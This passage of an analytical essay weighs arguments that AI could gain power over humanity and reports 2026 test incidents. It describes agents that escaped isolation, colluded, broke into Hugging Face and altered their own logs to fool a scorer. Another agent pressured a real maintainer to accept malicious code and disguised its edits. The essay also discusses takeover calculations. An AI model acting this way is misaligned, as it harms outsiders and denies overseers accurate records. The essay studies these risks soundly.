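Humans may also owe their position to something more specific than intelligence. Carlsmith notes that a single human with no education or equipment would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He also points out that chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved, while people can influence many aspects of how they build AI systems and what access those systems get. Developers may still use that influence badly.

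### Accumulated knowledge and cooperation

Grace extends the point about education into an objection to the idea that outdoing individual people brings power over humanity. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes most of what he has to the intelligence of millions of other people, who wrote down what they learned and built banks, shipping lines and telephone networks. Grace observes that even within modern society, geniuses live much like everyone else.

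In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher David Barack and the AI researcher Andrew Jaegle defend a general version of this idea. They argue that the ability to perform tasks belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents. If the context changes, the performance will generally change too, so Bob would not do well in Alice's world.

Grace concludes that people who expect a slightly superhuman system to invent superhuman weapons are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted mathematician of the century, working on it. Someone somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might have saved the project a good deal of effort, but could not have built the bombs alone.

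Grace herself gives the main reply, which is that AI systems can read much of what humanity has written, so they do not start in the Stone Age. Her best guess is that they will easily beat people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating with one another, which might put them in an even better position than the simple comparison of intelligence suggests. She has some doubts, because people also learn by copying habits and working alongside others, and a factory contains knowledge that even its owner could not write down. The beginners in the biology trial ran into this limit of written knowledge when they found videos more useful than any single AI model.

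So Grace's objection works well against a single system that is somewhat better than the best human, but less well against many systems that share what they know. In either case, it shifts the relevant evidence to how many systems there are, what they can reach, and whether anyone cooperates with them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel places even more weight on cooperation in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. This definition makes it trivially true that intelligence brings power, but we can't use it to conclude anything about systems trained to be good at programming. He thinks powerful people have power mostly because many others accept their authority and work with them. He contrasts them with Richard Trevithick, who invented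 the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, though Britain as a whole gained enormously from having many people like him.

A commenter on Patel's essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of a model would not need to win anyone's trust to work together. This is a fair answer about cooperation among AI systems, but it does not explain how they would get people to cooperate, and people currently own the land, power stations and computers.

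### How many copies

Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He assumes for the sake of argument that the systems can do whatever a person working remotely can do and have decided to coordinate against us.

Karnofsky's estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose training takes *C* operations, and running one copy at human speed takes *r* operations per second. Whoever trained the model could then use the same amount of computing to run copies, and would get *C*/*r* seconds of work. Karnofsky takes *C* to be 10³⁰ and *r* to be 10¹⁴, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming human-level AI arrives around 2036. That gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, of work.

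The number of copies that could run at the same time depends on how long the training took:

| Length of training | Copies the same hardware can run at once |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.16 billion |
| 1 year | 317 million |
| 3 years | 106 million |

Faster training requires more hardware, which can then run more copies. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies running for about a year each corresponds to the middle row. He compares them with a world working-age population of about five billion. Since a copy can work day and night, 317 million of them would work as many hours as 1.4 billion people each working 2,000 hours a year.

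The total is only as reliable as its two inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure and the same training run, the total would be about 32 million copies. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would raise the total, but for a system that arrives later. Even 32 million is hundreds of times the staff of a large technology company.

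Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects fewer copies but faster ones. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that, at the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, the computing resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million of them would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. He adds that the physical world may slow them down, and the effect could be large. If half the time on a research project goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, thinking 100 times faster makes the project only about twice as fast.

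These numbers partly address Grace's point about the Manhattan Project, since 317 million copies would outnumber its workforce by about 3,000 to one. But most people on the project built and ran industrial plants, which software would need robots or human workers to do. Karnofsky replies that AI systems could recruit human allies, operate machines remotely and earn money to buy what they need. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. The comparison is convincing for theft and sabotage but less so for making weapons, because every helper and factory gives someone another chance to notice, and Carlsmith observes that manufacturing can require large and visible infrastructure.

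People could also switch the computers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but expects a large population of them to find a way round it, for instance by having human allies rent servers or by appearing to do their assigned work. They would have to avoid serious mistakes until they were strong enough to resist being switched off. The more copies take part, the more opportunities for one to be caught.

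Grace had complained that the basic argument for AI risk doesn't specify how much new thinking AI systems would supply. She thinks systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Karnofsky calculates an amount, but Grace also asks how much of the thinking would be aimed at gaining power. If 99% of the 317 million copies did the work people gave them, about 3 million would be left for a takeover, and some of the others might be guarding against it.

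Karnofsky's premise that the systems all coordinate against us therefore matters as much as their number. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a reason to take that premise seriously. If a handful of companies each run a million copies of a few models, he says, about ten minds get to decide almost everything. Copies with the same values would agree easily. They would also share blind spots, so a method that catches one of them misbehaving might work on the rest. If different companies' models do not side with one another, people would also have large numbers of AI systems to defend them.

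### How far above human level

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a sufficiently superior system would win even though nobody can say how. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can predict that they will lose. They think a sceptic who demands to know exactly how an artificial superintelligence would defeat humanity is likewise asking for something a weaker player can never provide.

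But chess begins with equal forces, and an engine that has lost most of its pieces can lose to a mediocre player. An AI system might begin with no property, legal rights or army. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that we only partly know the rules of the real world, unlike those of chess, so a more capable opponent may use means that we did not think possible. They give the example of Aztecs who had never seen guns facing Spanish soldiers. The example shows how technology can surprise people, but the Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs. They had inherited better weapons from their society, and many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic helped them. The example therefore supports Grace's account of where power comes from at least as well as it supports the idea that the more intelligent side wins.

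The argument also requires a lot of room for improvement above human performance, which Grace calls "headroom" and thinks varies by task. Nobody can beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses. Better forks would not be worth much, because people already get most of what a fork can offer. Weather is chaotic, so even a vastly superior forecaster probably could not predict much further ahead. Headroom is likely to be greater where speed of thought is the main limit, or where people use clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, so the variation is more a reason to examine tasks one by one than a reason for reassurance.

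The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, who may work in teams and use simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as anything can be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that by human ability they meant what people can do with the tools they have mastered, not biological limits. They think a trained team with modest tools can already extract almost all the useful information in the available data.

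The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues counts somewhat against the second prediction, since the AI outdid professional canvassers at getting people to donate money. However, the sums were small, many people are glad to give to charity, and the canvassers worked without AI tools. A fair test would ask people to do something they would clearly regret, and would let the human persuaders use software during the conversation.

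Grace makes the same point about tools in general. An AI system that makes art might be much faster than an artist of 2015 but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who has art software too. She acknowledges that a system acting for itself could keep some advantages. It might use its abilities more smoothly than a person uses a tool, and it would have access to the final goal at every stage. She expects these advantages to matter most in brief, fast tasks, and less in large, one-off decisions, where a person has time to consult the software. People with tools would therefore be at the greatest disadvantage in fast-moving conflicts, such as an attack on a computer network.

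Comparing AI with people who have AI also assumes that the people's tools will work for them. If a company relies on one model to check another and the two collude, the company's own tool is working against it. And a manager who approves every recommendation because nobody on the staff can evaluate it has little power over the outcome, however capable the tool is.

Grace also doubts that intelligence beats other advantages such as money, allies and social standing. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a useful advantage but far from domination. A natural reply is that all humans are close together in ability, so the comparison is weak evidence about a much larger gap. Grace answers that human ability often varies widely. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while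 the gap between amateur play and random moves is between 400 and 2,800 points.

Her evidence does show that a moderate mental advantage brings only moderate power. It is less informative about systems like those Amodei describes, because no gifted person can think 100 times faster than everyone else or make a million copies of themselves.

### Companies as a counterexample

Corporations already do things no individual could. They pursue goals that differ from what is best for humanity, and they seek influence. Grace rewrites the basic argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and finds that most of it still reads just as well. Since hardly anyone thinks corporations are about to wipe out humanity, she concludes that the argument proves too much.

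An obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to journalists, and who would not survive the end of the world. Carlsmith adds that corporations exceed individuals mainly at work that many people can do in parallel, and that human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them in important ways. A company with no humans in it would lack those limits. Grace anticipates this kind of answer and accepts that it may be right. If it is, the argument for AI risk has to include this difference between corporations and AI, because the premise that something more capable than any person is pursuing bad goals is not enough.

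Patel thinks AI is most likely to gain power through automated firms that outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than through a single AI system that outthinks humanity. Such firms would have the legal standing, bank accounts and customers that a lone system lacks, but they would also have owners. Grace points out that if owners keep what their AI systems earn, the systems accumulate nothing and are at a severe disadvantage to people. The firms' owners might become extremely powerful, which is a different danger from AI systems gaining power themselves.

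### Power that people hand over

People might give an AI system power, in which case it would not need to seize it. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* lists several reasons why a system's creators might set it free or even put it in charge of a large company: they might want to keep up with competitors, have criminal aims, believe that the system deserves freedom, feel confident that it is safe, or be desperate, for example because they are dying. A system may also have control without formal authority. For example, if its advice to a company has never been wrong, no manager will want to risk their job by ignoring it.

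Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. On this view, the objection that an AI system has no army or money holds only at the start. People who hand over power to AI systems can also lose influence gradually, even if no system turns against them.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the handover will be quick or complete. They too distinguish capability from power, and they argue that power is what matters for AI's effects on society. Humans today are far more powerful than their ancestors because of technology, not better brains. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who expect superintelligence tend to assume that more capable models will be more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor do not. They point out that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, in laws, institutions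 and people's willingness to use it. A system cannot remove these limits just by improving its own design.

Their evidence is that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as assessing insurance risks, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. But one of their examples shows how a poor system can be given an important role. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had looked accurate in internal tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals were using it in patient care before anyone found out that in practice it missed two thirds of cases.

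The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it does not settle whether the external limits will hold. Some limits, such as the time a drug trial takes, do not depend on day-to-day choices, but others are decisions that people can reverse. A board that keeps an AI system out of its payment software this year may let it in next year because a rival has done so. dkalish mentions pressure from profit and from competition between the United States and China. A system that excels at persuasion or hacking might also weaken some of these limits itself.

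*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption takes time, but its author still expects AI to change human life more than any earlier technology has. Slow adoption leaves more time to notice problems and respond, but it does not determine how much power AI systems will eventually have. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to predict that far ahead, and they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively.

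### How much power is enough

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. A system that fell far short of this could still do terrible damage, so Sotala introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages that is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill at least ten million people.

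Ten million deaths would be about 0.12% of the world's population. Both world wars killed more people than that, and only human intelligence was involved. Sotala notes that anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war. A system with the right access could therefore have a major strategic advantage without being superhuman at everything, or perhaps at anything. Sotala uses the term "crucial capabilities" for the abilities that would be enough to do major damage, and discusses social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

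Catastrophe does not require a single dominant system either. Carlsmith observes that no one human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run. Many AI systems with similar abilities could leave people with no say either, even while competing with one another.

Competition could also lead a system to act before it is strong enough to win. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of taking control today, and would have a 60% chance in two years if no rival moved first. If a rival is 90% likely to move first, waiting gives the system only a 6% chance, so it has better odds if it acts now. It would probably fail, but the attempt might kill millions of people. Sotala describes a future in which several such systems do catastrophic damage before people contain them. One disaster might make the next more likely, because governments coping with the first would find it harder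 to cooperate and plan ahead.

The lower standard makes it easier to argue that AI could bring about a catastrophe, but the catastrophe need not be existential. Humanity recovered from both world wars, for example. The lower standard also shares a problem with Carlsmith's definition. A major strategic advantage is by definition enough to pose a catastrophic risk, and no test of the system alone can show that it has one. Sotala explains why with the example of biological weapons, where the skill an attacker needs depends on how well the world can defend itself. The same system might have a major strategic advantage when vaccines take twelve months to produce and lose it once they take three weeks.

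## Whether an AI system would use its abilities against people

The third assumption is that an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would use that power to do harm, either because a person directs it to or without anyone wanting it to. Most of the philosophical writing on AI risk concerns the second possibility. For a long time that writing relied almost entirely on argument, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of a real company, and other agents tried to deceive real people, during tests in which nobody had told them to do either.

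### From having goals to fighting over them

Similar versions of this four-step argument appear in Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) and in work by Bales and colleagues.

1. The system pursues goals. It chooses actions because of the results it expects from them, and keeps doing so over long periods.
2. Its goals differ from those of the people who built it or use it.
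3. Power would help it achieve those goals, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.
4. It therefore tries to gain power, and acts against people who stand in its way.

Without the first step, a system has no use for power. A translation program may misread a contract, but it will not resist the person who corrects it. The second step is a source of conflict, though often a minor one, since people with different aims live next door to each other without trouble. The third step is why minor differences might matter. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if energy is scarce and each project might fail for lack of it, they become rivals. The fourth step is a decision to seek power. A system that could use more power might still not try to get it, because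 the attempt would not be worthwhile or because it does not look for such opportunities.

All of this requires AI systems to have goals in some sense, but Bales and colleagues point out that it doesn't require them to be conscious or to have humanlike desires. Carlsmith expects AI systems to have goals because goal-directed systems are useful and because training may produce them even if developers don't intend it. Both reasons also appear in Grace's outline. The researcher Eric Drexler replies that developers can and should build very capable systems without goals of the relevant kind. Whether or not he is right about what is possible, companies now build agents that work towards an objective for days at a time, including the agents in the July incidents.

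### The orthogonality thesis

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would not necessarily treat people well. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding the best means to an end, and that skill can serve almost any end, much as a good lawyer can argue either side of a case.

But the orthogonality thesis establishes only that high intelligence and terrible goals can occur together, not how likely this is. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a similar point, which Bales and colleagues discuss. The goals of future systems will depend on what developers intend, what the technology allows and what the training material contains, so they will not be drawn at random from all possible goals. The thesis could be true even if every system anyone builds has harmless goals. Bales and colleagues add that anyone who thinks future goals might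 be more or less arbitrary should give clearer reasons than the literature has so far.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through the argument. They accept that skill at finding means can go with any goal. But they think a system could threaten humanity only if it had a general intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on its own goals and change them. A system with that ability would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep a monstrous goal. If they are right, no single meaning of "intelligence" makes it true both that intelligence can go with any goal and that it could make a system a threat to humanity.

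One reply is to make the argument without the word "intelligence". Bales and colleagues note that the argument needs only systems that are highly capable at tasks that help with gaining power, such as developing weapons or making money on the stock market. Müller and Cannon would then have to show that nothing can be good enough at those tasks without also examining its final goals, which seems doubtful. A general, for example, must constantly revise plans as events unfold, but need never ask whether the war is just. Bales and colleagues also observe that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their final goals. These people had general intelligence in the ordinary human sense, so it is hard to see why a machine would be unlikely to combine such intelligence with unexamined goals.

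### How training can produce the wrong goals

Better evidence for the second step comes from the way developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things without being told how to do the task, a program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. This can go wrong in two main ways.

The score may not measure what the designer wants. OpenAI once trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in one place, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming. Hadshar also describes a case that harmed people, a healthcare screening system in use in 2019 that had learned to predict the cost of each patient's care. Because American hospitals spent less on Black patients,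 the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

A system may also learn the wrong goal from a correct score, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. Picking up shields helped against the monsters. When the researchers moved the agent to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although they were no longer useful. In training, nobody could have told from its behaviour whether the agent was pursuing safety or shields.

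Hadshar reviewed the research, interviewed six existential-risk researchers, and found strong evidence of specification gaming but only sparse and ambiguous evidence of goal misgeneralization. No example of either had been catastrophic. Hadshar cites an experiment in which more capable agents departed further from the intended goal when the score was faulty, sometimes suddenly. If that holds generally, a fault that looks harmless in a weak system does not reliably predict how a stronger one will behave.

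Grace doubts that such faults would produce goals bad enough for a catastrophe. People disagree about values too, so a system whose values were as close to yours as your neighbour's are would be no worse than letting your neighbour decide. The danger depends on whether training gets a system's values close enough to ours, and nobody knows how close they need to be. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because a goal that leaves out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, could lead to a future that people would find worthless. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks terrible too, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values can forget boredom in the same way that a child drawing a face from memory can forget the nose.

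This is a fair criticism of the idea that any small error is fatal. Its weakness is the comparison with generated faces, which anyone can check by looking. A reader of Grace's essay pointed out that values are not directly visible, so a system must learn them from behaviour that includes human errors and lapses. Grace also makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its developers want until it is free to pursue its own. Bales and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Its real goals might be nothing like the ones in its training, and its behaviour during training would not reveal the difference.

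### Power as a means to an end

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the third step of the argument. A system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or to rent computers that search for proofs. It could also prove more theorems if nobody switched it off. The thesis covers a wide range of goals but not all of them, since a system whose goal was to do nothing would have no use for money.

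Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems in 2021 that make part of this idea exact. As a simple example, suppose a machine can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and then choose among four others. If each of the five outcomes has a random value, drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best outcome requires staying on is 4/5. With *n* outcomes available to a machine that stays on, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% when *n* is 99. The machine stays on because most of the outcomes that could be best require it to, even though survival has no value of its own in this example.

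The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that results of this kind do not establish that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. The example shows why they might fall short. It averages over random goals, whereas developers choose what to reward. If they successfully train the machine to value being switched off on request, the 99% figure no longer applies to it. The example also assumes that the machine always makes the best possible choice, which no real system does. "Power" here means only having more outcomes to choose from, so a machine can keep power in this sense without harming anyone, for example by not walking off a cliff.

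J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list of convergent subgoals, again with randomly chosen desires. He found that rational agents would tend to preserve their existing desires and prefer choices that leave them more options later. He did not find that they would generally tend to acquire resources or improve themselves. Bales and colleagues object that these negative results rest on the unrealistic assumption that desires are random. If a company trains a system to make as much money as possible, for example, it will seek resources regardless of what agents with random desires tend to do.

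Peter Salib has raised a separate doubt about self-improvement. A system might refuse to build a more capable successor because it may be unable to control the successor's goals, and would then face the same danger from its creation as people do from theirs. This would remove self-improvement from the list of subgoals but leave the others, since a system can resist shutdown or gather money without redesigning itself.

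### Weak goals, short horizons and expensive takeovers

Grace accepts that a perfectly consistent maximizer, which always does whatever best serves a single goal, would have reason to want control over everything. But perfect maximization takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so real systems fall between a maximizer and a thermostat. A thermostat tends to keep a room at 68 degrees, while a perfect maximizer with the goal of keeping it there might upgrade the house, fund research and build a mining empire to protect that temperature.

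Grace thinks there may be many useful systems towards the thermostat end of this range. One could reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of rules for different situations, without being designed to search for new and strange ways of doing it. Buyers might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. And if strong maximizers are as dangerous as the argument claims, their smaller misjudgements would put customers off long before any catastrophe.

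A common reply is that inconsistent systems will make themselves more consistent, because inconsistency is wasteful. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples could pay for one swap after another and end up with the fruit they started with. Grace answers that some pressure like this may exist, but nobody has shown how strong it is. A system that corrects one odd preference may still have circular preferences.

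Whether a system would try to take over also depends on how far ahead its goals reach. Only very long-term goals would make it worth taking over the universe, and Grace sees limited commercial reason to train systems with such goals, since people plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead. A reader replied that a system much faster than people could do a lot in a short time. This reply weakens Grace's point more for harms that take days, such as an attack on computers, than for a project to rule the world.

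Even a system with long-term goals has to consider how hard a takeover would be. Grace would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would presumably help, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that the plan is laughable. An AI system might find a takeover much easier than Grace would. We can use a rough calculation to see when an attempt would be worthwhile. Suppose full control would give the system everything it values, which we count as 1. Doing its job as intended gives it *c*, and a failed takeover gives it nothing. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is worth *p* on average, so the system does better by attempting a takeover than by doing its job only if *p* is greater than *c*.

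If a system wants to prove one particular theorem, and has a 95% chance of doing so with the computers it already has, trying to seize control is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 95%. A system that wants to prove as many theorems as possible, for as long as the universe lasts, gets almost nothing it values from its assigned role, so even a small chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether a system can more or less satisfy its goals within that role. The calculation also applies only to systems that weigh up all their options in this way, and Grace's first objection was that many would not.

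### Measuring tendencies instead of abilities

Most AI safety tests measure capability. To find the most a system can do, testers give it clear instructions, remove the filters that would make it refuse, and let it try many times. A single success shows that the ability exists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* mainly reports results of this kind, including a perfect score for its model GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

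A test of propensity has to leave the system a choice. If the testers order a model to attack a network, they don't learn whether it would do so unasked. The test also measures how often a model behaves badly, rather than the most it is able to do, and that rate can change with the wording of the task, how hard it is to succeed honestly, and whether the model can tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves badly in one task out of 10,000 will look safe in most tests, but will behave badly about 100 times a day if customers give it a million tasks a day.

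Measurements of ability and propensity are hard to separate. In its tests of hacking ability, the UK's AISI tracks what it calls cheating, meaning any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action a model takes to achieve its task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI announced in July that every model it tested had tried to cheat at least sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Both July incidents also took place in tests of ability, where agents were assigned to attack computers. The incidents are informative about propensity, but they come from a setting that makes hacking unusually likely.

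### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a practice target. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began on 11 July, and about 700 of those 1,200 agents took part in it.

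Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Here, words such as "expected" and "hoped" refer to what the agents wrote in that reasoning.

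About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody had built the experimental model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into with the specified flaw. Within hours the agents had found a shortcut to the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer, and less to steal answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have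 passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The calculation about takeovers helps to explain this behaviour. An agent with an impossible task gains nothing by following the rules, so *c* is zero and any chance of success makes breaking them worthwhile. But the calculation does not explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but expected it to help the group's research on cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another,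 but the investigators did not examine this.

The agents' reasoning shows that they could recognise an ethical problem, yet nearly all of them carried on. This seems to count against Müller and Cannon's suggestion that a system able to reflect on its goals would move towards ethical ones, though they could answer that a brief remark in a chain of reasoning is not the deep reflection they meant. The incident also shows that some current agents are unlike the harmless rule-followers Grace described, since they spent days looking for new and strange ways to get a passing score.

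Much of what the agents did looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. They gained unauthorized access to systems, recruited helpers and tried to control what others could see of their work, because this helped them towards a goal that did not itself involve power. But their interest in power seems to have depended on its usefulness. One agent that had coordinated hundreds of others hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in the attack, though its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

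Some of the agents also tried to hide what they were doing. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed clear interest in altering the logs of their own actions, and about 7% managed to do so in places, always in small experiments. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, never people. This offers some reassurance about their aims but very little about the consequences, because people rely on the same logs to find out what an agent has done.

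The investigators had so much material that they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which could have made the agents' conduct look more innocent than it was. The terms of the investigation also excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour, both of which are important for any argument about catastrophe.

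### AISI's 122 test runs

Later that month AISI had a similar incident with fewer agents. It was testing seven models on two simulated networks and had given them internet access so that they could download tools. The developers' filters against misuse were off. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

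Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The other two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one such action occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of Sol's 35, and none of the other five models' 44.

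These rates are less precise than they look because some runs influenced others. One agent left public instructions for using its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. The 44 runs without misbehavior are also too few to show that the other five models are safe. Even if all five misbehave at the same rate, the results are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task and that deception emerged as a by-product. As at OpenAI, some agents had reason to think they could not succeed by legitimate means, here because their instructions contained errors. But in some runs an agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended, so impossible tasks are only part of the cause.

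How clear the limits were is open to dispute. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid using the open internet in this way or manipulating people, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. Most human security testers would understand without being told that a list of permitted targets excludes strangers on the internet.

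The agents may also have thought that the people were part of the exercise. The programmer Simon Willison, who found the incident unsurprising given the test conditions, quotes AISI's technical paper as saying it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model did not recognise this, its behaviour is weaker evidence that it was willing to harm anyone, but the maintainer was in just as much danger. An agent that cannot reliably tell a simulation from the real world may do real damage while reasoning as if it were in a simulation.

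### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

After these incidents, AISI built a test of this tendency. It gave models the opportunity to carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on, in a fully simulated environment. Nobody asked the models to attack, and the targets were out of scope. AISI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's filters off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

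OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports its safety tests, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to get round controls or make unauthorised transactions in realistic office and web-browsing tasks.

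Both sets of results could be correct. Ordinary programming offers few reasons to attack anyone, while AISI's simulation was about hacking, so a model could improve in the first setting and get worse in the second. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are limited by the ability of models to recognise tests. The results for Sol alone show how much depends on the setting and on what the testers count:

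| AISI test | What AISI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests reported in July | Attempts at any out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% of tests | Every model did so at least sometimes |
| Simulated networks with internet access | Runs with unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 1 of 35 runs (3%) | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Supply-chain simulation | Completed attacks that nobody had requested | 6.3% of runs | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% of runs |

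The last row also mixes ability with tendency, because a model has to attempt an attack and then succeed at it. If both models had made an attempt in 35% of runs, Astra would reach 29.2% by succeeding in 83% of its attempts, and Sol would reach 6.3% by succeeding in 18%. The whole difference would then come from Astra's greater skill. AISI describes attack activity as more frequent in its summary, which suggests that attempts increased too, but only separate figures for attempts and successes would show by how much. The distinction matters to developers because a model can become more dangerous by succeeding more often, even if it doesn't attempt more attacks.

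### Is there a lasting aim to gain power?

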